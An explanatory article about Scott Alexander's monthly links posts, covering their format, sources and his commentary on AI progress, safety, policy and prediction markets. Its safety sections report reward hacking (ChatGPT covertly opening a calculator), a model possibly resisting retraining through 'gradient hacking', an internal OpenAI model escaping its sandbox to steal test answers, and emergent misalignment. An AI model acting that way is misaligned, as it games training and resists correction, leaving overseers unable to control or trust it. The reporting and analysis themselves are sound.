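# Scott Alexander's Monthly Links Posts on Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten

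## What the links posts are and how an issue is put together

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and blogger. He wrote Slate Star Codex (SSC) from 2013 to 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), since January 2021. Alongside his essays and book reviews, he publishes a links post every month or two. Each is a numbered list of things he has found online, with his comments, usually titled "Links For" and the month. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2026* (2026) covers the hut of the witch Baba Yaga, the price of an antidepressant, the Supreme Court of Switzerland and a humanoid frog in Ohio. A large share of its items are about artificial intelligence.

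In June 2020 Alexander took SSC offline because a New York Times reporter who was writing about it intended to print his full name. Alexander objected that this could hurt his patients and put him in danger. About seven months later he started Astral Codex Ten on Substack, a platform for newsletters with paying subscribers, and revealed his surname, Siskind, himself. His reader surveys have found a mostly male audience in which computing is the most common line of work.

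Many of those readers belong to the rationalist community or are close to it. This loose movement grew up around Alexander's blogs and LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members care about reasoning well, which for them includes putting numerical probabilities on their beliefs, and many fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The movement overlaps with effective altruism (EA), which tries to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. EA donors have funded malaria nets, campaigns for farm animals and research on AI safety. Alexander is part of this world, and he sometimes assumes that his readers are too. In the April issue, he recommends a long review of meditative experiences but admits that it is probably too dense for anyone who doesn't already know the scene it comes from.

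### How monthly the series is

The series goes back to the early years of SSC. Titles then often gave the month and year in figures and added a pun. The issue for January 2017, the month of Donald Trump's first inauguration, was "Links 1/17: Inaugurl Address". ACX titles no longer have puns. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, an unofficial index of the blog, lists an issue from the end of 2021 as "Links For December", with no year, and issues for May, August and September 2023 with the year included.

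Recent links posts have come out closer to every two months than monthly. *The Argument*, the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's page on an online magazine, dates the September 2025 issue to the 4th of that month and also lists a December issue. An October issue came out between them. The 2026 issues were for February, April and July. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists the year's posts up to about the middle of April, shows the February issue followed by ten numbered open threads (the blog's regular free-for-all discussions) and no further links post.

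Alexander saves links up, so a skipped month makes the next issue longer or later. He explains at the end of Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 1)* (2026) that he had let too many accumulate and would post the other half the following week. Part 1 ends at item 40, and Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) runs from 41 to 80. April's single post had almost as many. The backlog also makes the series a poor source of timely news. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, for example, came out in May and appeared in the list in July.

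The issue for the second half of July may still be the latest. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the official audio version of the blog, has no links episode dated from 5 September to 20 November 2026. This is weak evidence, since the podcast may have skipped an issue.

### The parts of an issue

Each recent issue opens with a bracketed note in which Alexander warns that he has not checked every link. The numbered items follow, and the numbers let commenters say which item they mean, except when a number is repeated. April's list ends at 75 but has 76 items because it uses 28 twice, for a Bernie Sanders interview and for a think tank's crime strategy.

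The first item in a links post is usually a curiosity unrelated to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For September 2025* starts with the question of whose genome the Human Genome Project mapped (mostly that of an anonymous sperm donor from Buffalo, New York). *Links For October 2025* starts with a woman who claimed to be the Mary of "Mary Had a Little Lamb". *Links For February 2026* starts with the fact that the world's nine most valuable companies all began on the American West Coast. Eight are technology companies, and the ninth is the Saudi state oil company, which began as a subsidiary of Standard Oil of California.

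Alexander uses several recurring labels. "H/t", for "hat tip", credits whoever led him to the link, most often a Twitter user. "(X)" after a link means it leads to X, formerly Twitter. He uses "(X)" repeatedly in July and not at all in April, and even in July he leaves it off many Twitter items, where the user's handle already shows the source.

"Claim" is the most important label for readers who want to rely on an item. Alexander puts it before assertions, for example that 15% of young adults with human partners also use AI companions, mostly in secret, or that schools' efforts to catch AI cheating are making students write worse. He doesn't define the label, but he seems to use it when he is passing something on without vouching for it. He doesn't use it consistently, so its absence doesn't mean he endorses an item. Part 2 of the July issue, for instance, doesn't put the label on a cardiologist's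 tweet that the shingles vaccine cuts the risk of dementia by 24%.

Alexander uses "related" to connect neighbouring items, and plays with variants such as "slightly related", "extremely related" and "and still more related". He calls a 1905 film of Istanbul "extremely related" to a South Carolina campaign advertisement blaming Senator Lindsey Graham for the fate of Hagia Sophia. Other chains follow one subject. In Part 1 of the July issue, item 18 links to a reader's long essay on artistic taste, which Alexander had also written about. Item 19 is about a writer, Cairo Smith, who plans an entirely serious epic poem about modern war because commenters on the taste debate had argued over whether anyone could write one. Item 20 is about a Twitter user who posted a real Monet, called it an AI imitation, and invited people to explain why it was worse than the real thing. Thousands did, pointing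 to its weak cohesion and odd colours.

The next item has no "Related" label, but Alexander connects it to the Monet. It concerns Joseph Palmer, an early American beard-wearer whose neighbours tried to shave him by force. Almost no men in Britain or America wore beards between the 1730s and the 1850s, and Alexander says he would never have guessed this, although he had seen plenty of portraits of clean-shaven Founding Fathers. He treats the Monet and the beards as reminders of two different biases, a comparison that a reader who clicked on only one of the links would miss.

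Items range from a title, or a few words above a chart, to small research notes. One such note covers *Lanmaoa asiatica*, an edible mushroom that in overdose makes people see gnomes and elves. Alexander reports that nobody has identified the chemical responsible, no online vendor sells the mushroom, and there is no good information on dose. He ends by asking anyone who knows more to email him.

At the other extreme, item 59 of July is an ordinary blog post in all but its numbering. It runs to more than 900 words and discusses the money that AI companies may soon send to charity. Alexander starts from the roughly $300 billion in equity held by OpenAI's associated foundation and the $100 billion or so that Anthropic's employees might give after the company's stock-market listing, which was then still to come. If the holders gave away a tenth of this each year, charities would receive $40 billion.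 That is small compared with the $500 billion a year of American philanthropy, but EA causes receive perhaps $5 billion, so even a quarter of the new money would triple their funding. He then goes through other people's proposals for spending it, including large prizes for solving verifiable problems in AI safety, and discloses that he has done paid grantmaking work for one of the funds he discusses.

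### Where the links come from

Many of the links go to Twitter posts or to things Alexander heard about on Twitter. Newsletters on Substack, where he also publishes, are another large source. Much of the trivia comes from Wikipedia, sometimes quoted at length, and items tagged "Best of Less Wrong" come from the rationalists' forum. Readers also send things in. The taste essay came from a reader who emailed him, and another reader's new dating app got its own item.

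Other items follow up on Alexander's earlier posts. In one post, he had argued that polls on very rare beliefs mostly measure people trolling the pollster, and had suggested testing this with an idea so absurd that nobody could hold it. The April issue reports that Rob Ross and colleagues did so by asking 1,044 Australians whether the Canadian military was secretly breeding an army of super-intelligent giant raccoons. Ten percent agreed, while the title of his original post had put the figure at 4%. The July issue follows up on sperm counts. In 2023 Alexander had judged the evidence for a decline shaky, and a newer meta-analysis, which pools many studies, found no evidence that concentrations were falling.

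The podcast brings the lists to people who don't read the blog. According to Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* (2026), it has run since 2017 and had reached 1,157 episodes by late spring 2026, with a median length of 21 minutes. Links episodes run more than twice as long. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Links For February 2026* (2026) lasts 48 minutes and the April episode lasts 46. The audio also comes out later than the posts. The February reading is dated 10 March, and Play Podcasts dates the April one 8 May. Some items hardly work in audio, such as one in July that consists of a photograph in which the reader has to find a cat.

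### One item in full: do Republican-led states grow faster?

Alexander sometimes does more than pass a link along. Item 45 of the April issue, for example, brings together three writers who disagree about "red" (Republican-leaning) and "blue" (Democratic-leaning) states.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, argues that gross domestic product (GDP) has grown faster in red states than in blue ones, and that this proves the superiority of red states' small-government policies. James Medlock, a pseudonymous defender of the welfare state, suggests instead that red states may only be catching up, since blue states are still richer on average. Poorer economies often grow faster than rich ones for a while because they can adopt methods that already work elsewhere and attract firms with cheaper land and labour. If so, the difference in growth is weak evidence about policy.

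Peter Miller's objection is more basic. He argues that Hanania's numbers are wrong and that red states haven't been growing faster at all. If Miller is right, there is no gap for Medlock to explain. Alexander reports that a quick check with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supported Miller.

Alexander argues that California suffers from a kind of resource curse, the pattern in which an oil-rich country can put up with bad government for longer than a poor one. In most places, bad policies would make people poor, and poor voters would demand a change. That pressure is weak in California because its good weather, farmland and technology industry keep it rich whatever its government does. If the same holds for other blue states, prosperity allows bad policy to persist, and a comparison of growth rates can't isolate the effect of policy. Alexander therefore declines to conclude that blue-state policies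 are no worse, and he calls it foolish to draw simple causal conclusions in either direction.

This seems right as a warning about method, because wealth can shape policy just as policy shapes wealth, and a raw comparison of two groups of states mixes the two effects. It is much weaker as an argument about blue states. Alexander assumes that California's policies are bad, which is a large part of what Hanania and his critics are arguing about, and he offers no evidence that the pattern extends beyond California, only the suggestion that it plausibly does. Sunshine and good soil also help explain why California is rich, but they don't obviously explain how fast it grows, though the technology industry might.

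Alexander's annotation tells readers that Medlock disputes the cause while Miller disputes the fact, which they would have had to work out themselves from a bare list of the three links. He also gives an opinion. He doesn't say which years the three writers compared, or whether they measured total output or output per person. The choice of measure matters because a state that people are moving to can grow quickly in total without its residents getting richer. Readers still have to follow the links to find out whether Hanania or Miller counted correctly.

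## What the posts say about AI progress, safety and policy

Alexander is more partisan about AI than about state growth rates. He shares many rationalists' fear of advanced AI, and he sometimes works for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. His comments on AI news usually show which side he is on, so it helps to know how the other side would respond.

### Progress

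Astral Codex Ten's February links post reports that Steve Hsu, a physicist whom Alexander calls a friend of the blog, had announced the first physics article whose main idea came from an AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested applying a known test, the Tomonaga-Schwinger integrability conditions, to modified versions of quantum mechanics in which the rule for how a system evolves depends on the system's state. Roughly, the test checks whether such a theory gives the same answer however one slices spacetime into successive moments, as relativity requires.

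The paper passed peer review and appeared in a journal. Jonathan Oppenheim, another physicist, called it "science slop" that nobody should have published, somewhere between unoriginal, irrelevant and false. Alexander links to a video of the two men debating and thinks their views are closer than they sound. Both accept that the paper isn't a successful breakthrough, but Hsu still thinks it's an interesting exploration, while Oppenheim still thinks it's wrong and dull.

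Mathematics is easier to judge, because a computer can check a proof. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Oppenheim's complaints about Hsu's paper hardly apply to this proof.

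Alexander's longest comment on AI progress is in the second part of Astral Codex Ten's July issue, and it starts from a study of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

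Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue, had done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional canvassers by 5.9. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but they weren't significantly more persuasive.

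The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When AI was held to human length and speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Among both humans and AIs, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

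Alexander reports all this accurately, including the tie at human speed. In September, after his post, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a follow-up that AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and neither AI nor humans still had a detectable effect on giving. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points on attitudes after several months is far less alarming than the original result.

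Alexander thinks the study fits a pattern. People once thought they would recognise human-level AI when computers played chess, proved new theorems and made art, and dangerous AI when it broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment used to test it), lied to users or tried to escape monitoring. He argues that all of this has happened, and each time it felt like cheating. Superhuman persuasion has now arrived too, but for a boring reason and in a narrow setting, so it also feels as if it shouldn't count. He suspects sceptics of switching between the claim that AI could never out-persuade humans and the claim that it could never persuade anyone of anything in one second. He still doubts that AI will ever achieve such instant persuasion, but the human level was the only specific limit he found compelling, and AI has passed it.

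He is right that alarming events can look silly. Gwern.net's *July 2026 News* (2026) lists an internal OpenAI model that hacked its way out and then attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to steal the answers to a hacking test. But some milestones still impress people. Mowshowitz summarises the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction to the autumn's run of mathematical proofs as a string of "HOLY SHIT". The claim that no limit is in sight is also doubtful for persuasion. In the study, each doubling of the number of claims, such as from 12 to 24 or from 24 to 48, added about the same amount of persuasion, and readers will stop reading at some point.

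The same July issue covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model so good that many people said China had caught up with the United States. Alexander had written a few days earlier that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and he stood by this when people told him it hadn't aged well. He cites an essay in which the Twitter user scaling01 estimates the gap at about 6 months looking backward and 11 looking forward. The first figure presumably measures how long ago American models were as good as Kimi is now, and the second how long Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. The second is larger if the leaders are speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated 8 to 10 months.

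Alexander grants that people who saw China catching up had a point. He says Kimi's makers did a great deal with few resources and that even Meta and Google couldn't match them, and he asks for an analysis of how they did it. Astral Codex Ten's April links post had already linked to one possible explanation, Peter Wildeford's essay on distillation. In distillation, a developer queries a rival's model thousands of times and trains its own model on the answers. This takes few resources, but it is a poor way to overtake the model being copied.

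More recent estimates differ. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, reports one that open models, which anyone can download, trail by three to six months, a little less than Alexander's range. He also reports another, based on Anthropic's training data, that China won't catch up until late 2027. Alexander worried in July that Chinese open models were only three to six months from really dangerous hacking ability, so even his own position wasn't very reassuring.

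### Safety

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their makers or users intend. Astral Codex Ten's February links post has a comic example of it going wrong. OpenAI had apparently rewarded ChatGPT during training for using its built-in calculator, so on 5% of all user queries ChatGPT would covertly open the calculator, add 1 and 1, and do nothing with the result. The trainers presumably wanted correct arithmetic, but they rewarded opening the calculator. The needless sums were harmless, but the same mistake would matter more in a system that controlled something important.

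Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model in early 2024, resisted when experimenters tried to make it do evil things. Alexander had thought this was true of AIs in general, but later research suggested that it was peculiar to this model. The April post on Astral Codex Ten links to an explanation by Fiora Starlight on LessWrong.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that whatever led to a rewarded answer becomes more likely. Suppose a model reasons that it will comply with the letter of an exercise but keep its intention to do good, and then gives an amoral answer that the trainers reward. The reward strengthens all of that reasoning, including the good intention. Starlight argues that Claude 3 Opus became interested in goodness at some point in its training and then preserved that interest in this way. Safety researchers call this gradient hacking, which they had previously discussed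 mainly as a theoretical possibility.

Alexander finds the idea promising and offers to help anyone who wants to investigate it get funding. But it reconstructs one model's history after the fact, and he concedes that the model's devotion to the good may be partly roleplay. The mechanism would also work just as well for bad values. Even a well-meaning model that resists retraining is a problem if its makers have made a mistake they need to fix.

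The February issue also links to an essay by Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. Leike argues that alignment isn't solved but increasingly looks solvable. He thinks developers are doing fairly well at aligning today's models. Aligning superintelligence will be harder, but he argues that they needn't solve that problem themselves. If they can trust a model somewhat below that level, they can run many copies of it as alignment researchers and get thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months.

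Alexander calls Leike's plan the best hope available but doubts two of its assumptions. The first is that present alignment is deep, so a model that behaves well in familiar situations will also behave well in new ones. The second is that there is a "golden middle", a stage at which models are simple enough to align fully and already clever enough to do useful research on superintelligence. There is no such stage if models become able to do the research only when they also become able to deceive the people checking it.

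Alexander returned to the first doubt in the autumn, in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. It discusses experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code and found that it became immoral in general, even choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some safety researchers took this as good news, because a few good habits might spread in the same way, and developers wouldn't have to teach every virtue separately. Alexander finds some hope in this, but he notes that small changes easily push the models back and forth, which looks more like shallow alignment than deep.

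Alexander is less happy with Leike's boss, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who published a long essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in early 2026. The essay and a recent Anthropic paper known as "Hot Mess" struck Alexander as an attempt to shift concern from AIs that systematically seek power to something more like industrial accidents. This made him nervous, and he couldn't tell whether Anthropic believed in this shift because of private evidence, was trying to appeal to a sceptical government, was balancing internal factions, or had become a rich company promoting its own interests.

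Amodei's side has a reasonable case. He doesn't dismiss the danger of misaligned AI, but he denies that anyone has shown that training must produce a power-seeker, and he thinks real models are messier than the theory assumed. The "Hot Mess" paper found that as tasks get harder, models' failures look more like incoherent blunders than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Alexander doesn't answer this in the item. He appeals to what the smartest people he knows conclude from public evidence, which readers outside his circle can't easily check. His better point, which he credits to Leike, is that nobody yet knows what happens with highly capable agents, and evidence from weaker ones may not carry over.

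Since then, Anthropic's tone has become more urgent. Amodei's December essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out five things that AI legislation should include, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197*. In another essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander rejects the theory that AI companies' warnings are a plot to raise share prices or shut out competitors. He argues that independent experts are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

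### Policy

The main fight over AI policy in these posts, within the United States, is about who gets to regulate AI. Several states want to, but technology companies have been asking Congress for pre-emption, a federal law that would stop the states. The companies say that fifty sets of rules would be unworkable. Their opponents expect a Republican Congress to block state regulation and then pass no rules of its own.

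Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025) describes the second attempt to pre-empt state AI laws. A coalition of anti-tech liberals and anti-tech conservatives had defeated the first in June. Moderates then worked on a compromise that would trade the state laws for good federal ones, but harder-line supporters bypassed them and tried to put pre-emption without concessions into the annual defence bill. Much of the earlier coalition, joined by Republicans in state politics such as Florida governor Ron DeSantis, got it dropped. Alexander predicted that Trump would next issue an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, and Trump signed one that month. Alexander's account is clear but far from neutral, and he calls the people who wanted pre-emption without a compromise "extremists".

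Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who favours AI safety rules, was running for Congress at the same time. A political action committee (PAC) backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would spend heavily to stop him. Alexander thought this was backfiring. Bores used the attacks as a selling point and raised $1.2 million on his first day, and one of his opponents, Jami Floyd, asked the industry to stop trying to help her. Against candidates like Bores, the industry repeats the patchwork argument and adds the fear that regulation will hand the lead to China. Alexander does not report how the race ended in his 2026 links posts.

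The posts return to campaign money in the first part of Astral Codex Ten's July issue. Alexander looks at figures showing that self-funded campaigns mostly fail, adds effective altruists' poor record of backing candidates, and concludes that money does little for someone who wasn't already viable. This is plausible, but self-funders are a biased sample because many of them couldn't get anyone else to fund their campaigns.

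Alexander is angriest about chip sales to China. When Trump decided in December 2025 to let China buy some of America's best AI chips, Alexander wrote that the most charitable explanation was that the administration didn't believe AI mattered, and the least charitable was enormous bribes. He gave no evidence of bribery. He was particularly annoyed that people who oppose safety rules for fear of helping China had said nothing about the sales. By April he was writing "STOP SENDING US CHIPS TO CHINA!"

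Defenders of the sales argue that a ban pushes Chinese companies to build their own chip industry, while sales keep them dependent on American technology and bring in money for American firms. In July, Alexander responds to a cruder version of this argument, the claim that Kimi K3 proves sanctions only made China try harder. He replies that the same engineers would have far surpassed America if they'd had ten times the computing power. That is a good answer about the next few years, but it doesn't address the longer-term worry about a Chinese chip industry.

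The February issue includes an item related to this dispute. The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, noticed a dozen right-wing influencers attacking a chip-export bill within 27 hours, in nearly the same words. Two had written "AL" for "AI", a mistake that is easy to miss when copying from a shared document. Alexander says the obvious explanation is a paid campaign by Nvidia, which makes the chips. The copying is strong evidence that somebody organised the posts, but it doesn't show who paid.

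He is kinder to the AI companies on biological weapons. In July he links to a letter in which Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and others ask Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. He writes that most of these leaders have great opinions on everything except whether to build AI. He also welcomes planned talks on AI between the United States and China, and mocks commenters who say that no international agreement ever works. In that item he doesn't discuss how either country could check that the other was keeping its promises, which a more careful sceptic would ask.

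The July polls on data centres suggest that fights over AI projects are not always about AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, data centres are extremely unpopular, but few opponents give dislike of AI as their reason. They mention the environment, especially water and electricity. Only 9% of people support AI data centres, and 11% support ordinary internet ones. Factories that make AI chips meet much less opposition. Alexander concludes that Americans are badly confused about what harms the environment and have come to vilify data centres, as an earlier generation did nuclear power. Now 50% more people would accept a nuclear plant next door than would accept a data centre.

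The polls support his claim about people's motives better than his claim that they are confused. If people mainly hated AI, chip factories should bother them more, and a data centre with no AI in it should bother them less. But worrying about electricity isn't obviously a mistake. In February Alexander linked to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the country could generate enough power to keep scaling up AI until at least 2030, but that it would be expensive. People who live near a data centre may reasonably wonder whether their bills will include some of that expense.

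## Prediction markets, forecasts and the correction of errors

When Alexander can't tell what to make of a story, he often looks for a prediction market on it. Traders buy shares that pay out only if some event happens. If a share that would pay $1 sells for 40 cents, the price implies a 40% chance of the event. Manifold, a site he often cites, uses play money called mana.

In Astral Codex Ten's April 2026 links post, Alexander covers an entrepreneur who used ChatGPT to help design a cancer vaccine for his dog. The tumours shrank, but Alexander notes that this kind of tumour often changes size for no reason. He also cites a market that gave a 66% chance that people would still believe the story a year later. In the December 2025 post, he couldn't find a market on whether Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would win his appeal, so he used two others.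 One gave Bankman-Fried a 15% chance of serving less than ten years, and the other gave him a 15% chance of a pardon from Trump. Because a pardon would itself shorten his sentence, these figures imply that a successful appeal was unlikely.

### A check on hindsight

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, made by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements that exceeded his limit. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI, though human mathematicians improved on it within weeks. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, and nobody had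 aimed it at this problem in particular.

In Astral Codex Ten's July issue, Alexander suggests that before everyone claims to have known an AI result was coming, they look at a Manifold prediction market on whether something like it would happen before 2030. Less than three months before the result, the price was below 50%. Alexander adds that Manifold has a lot of AI believers, so the general public presumably expected it even less.

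This is a good use of a market, because people misremember how surprised they were, and a dated price is hard to dispute afterwards. But the price depends heavily on the wording of the question. Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* had 275 traders and stood at 71% in July 2025, ten months before OpenAI's announcement. Its test was easier, since a solution to any problem from three lists would count, and one of the lists was a whole book of unsolved problems in number theory. Still, anyone who bought shares in it can fairly claim to have expected something of this kind.

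Alexander doesn't name the market he used. A possible match is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which takes its conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Manifold had "before 2030" at 43% in December 2025 and 53% by mid-April. If this is his market, the price had already passed 50% a month before the result, and it came from only 24 traders. The unit distance result doesn't seem to have counted, because Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices, still listed the question as open, apparently in June, with "before 2027" at 21%.

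The shorter-dated prices support Alexander's point better than the one he chose. In December, the same small group of traders gave only a 13% chance that AI would solve one of the 129 conjectures before 2027. Many people who expected AI to eventually do important mathematics did not expect it that soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a broader review, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that most forecasters, including Todd, had expected it to be slower.

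### A market as a poll

The Manifold prediction market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* covers both accidental leaks and deliberate releases. Astral Codex Ten's February links post reports that the market's probability reached 86% in 2023, then fell to about 50% after Rootclaim, a group arguing for a lab leak, lost a public debate. It stayed there until mid-2025 and had dropped to 27% by February 2026.

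Alexander considers one possible cause, the discovery of a bat coronavirus with a site similar to COVID's furin cleavage site, a feature of the spike protein that helps the virus get into cells. Supporters of the lab-leak theory had argued that COVID's site was too strange to have evolved naturally. But the price had started falling before the discovery, and it kept falling afterwards.

The market's creator will settle it only when the evidence is about as strong as the evidence for human-caused climate change. If that never happens, the market stays open indefinitely. Traders who buy at a silly price in an ordinary market lose their money when it settles, but traders in this one may never learn whether they were right, and their profit depends mostly on what later traders will pay. Alexander therefore calls the market "barely more than a fancy poll", though he thinks that even a change in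 a fancy poll is interesting.

The market isn't a very precise poll. In April 2025 Manifold listed two markets on the lab leak at once, one at 52% and the other at 60%. The fall from 50% to 27% is much larger than that gap, so opinion among these traders probably did shift. Alexander also asks whether the fall reflects a wider decline in support for the theory. He can't learn this from the market, because its traders aren't a sample of any wider public. The price could also drop without new evidence for a natural origin. A leaked laboratory record could prove a lab leak at once, while a natural origin is harder to prove, so each year without such a record gives traders a reason to sell.

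In January 2025 Metaculus (2025), another forecasting site, nevertheless opened a question on whether the Manifold price would end the year above 68% or below 28%. It attracted 847 forecasters before Metaculus annulled it. A trader commenting on a related Manifold market, *When will we know that COVID-19 came from a laboratory?*, thought that market had been badly mispriced until they corrected it, and warned against citing low-quality markets as strong evidence.

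Alexander doesn't defer to the market himself. When he covered the bat virus in December, he moved from about 95% to 96% confidence in a natural origin, leaving perhaps 4% for a leak. He went no further because the virus didn't affect the best argument for a leak, which is that the pandemic began a few miles from the biggest laboratory doing risky coronavirus research in the Eastern Hemisphere.

### Can AI do the forecasting?

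Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original research on them, argued in the summer that there wasn't enough evidence to be sure AI superforecasters exist. Metaculus replied that Good Judgment seemed confused about the evidence, although Metaculus didn't claim certainty either. Good Judgment then responded. Astral Codex Ten's July issue links to all three pieces and suggests that newer evidence may have made the argument obsolete. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies comparing forecasters, had announced that several AI models were now "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters".

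That phrase means only that the difference in scores was small enough to be luck, given the number of questions. If the test was short, it could easily have missed a real human advantage. The result is still news because earlier models had been distinguishably worse, but it doesn't fully resolve Good Judgment's complaint about thin evidence. Alexander's other item adds that AI forecasters had started the season's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, badly and had since taken the lead.

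Superforecasters may also be easy to beat on questions about AI. Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

### Grading AI 2027

Alexander has more at stake in AI 2027, because he helped write it. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, with many checkable predictions. In it, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027.

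In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace.

Individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model scored only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

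The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices. They averaged by category. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought this was a worse measure. They also had to account for an error in a graph they had published. The length of coding task that AI could handle had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model. In July 2026 they added that newer data put overall progress closer to 75%.

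In April, Alexander relays the estimate that progress has run at 65% of the scenario's pace, and says the qualitative predictions seem mostly accurate, though harder to judge. He doesn't mention in that item that he co-wrote the scenario, but he had disclosed his work for the group in December, when he linked to an article it had written with sceptics of fast AI progress. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the scenario's numbers ran ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that even if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

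### Why the dates keep moving

Alexander had more trouble with the group's timelines, its forecasts of when AI will reach various levels of ability, than with the grades. He reports in the February issue that a new model had pushed most of them back by three to five years. His example is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The mode of the forecast was 2027–2028 and the median was 2029–2030.

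The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. They differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose somebody gives a 20% chance to 2027, 16% to 2028 and 14% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over all later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Alexander explains that the group's scenarios use modes because the scenarios are meant to describe the most likely world. People then hear the later medians and get angry because they think the story has changed.

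Sometimes the forecast really has changed. By April, Astral Codex Ten reports, the group had moved its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, from about 2028 to about 2030 and then back to about 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the latest shift. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of task AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as Kokotajlo had estimated before. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the requirement from reliably doing tasks that take a person three years to reliably doing tasks that take one year.

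Alexander defends all these changes to the timelines by comparing them to price changes in a prediction market, which should happen whenever news arrives. He complains that critics ignore the group whenever it shortens its timelines, but whenever it lengthens them, critics take this as proof that the whole thing was hype and that the dates will keep receding forever.

The forecast dates have since moved closer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly in August. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their main reason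 was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically.

Alexander was right that the changes could go in either direction, but people who change their minds often can still forecast badly. Lifland and colleagues admit that in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred three months later. Anyone who makes many forecasts will sometimes see an event that unlikely, but it would also be expected if the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues are now looking for the flaw. The new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, which had a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

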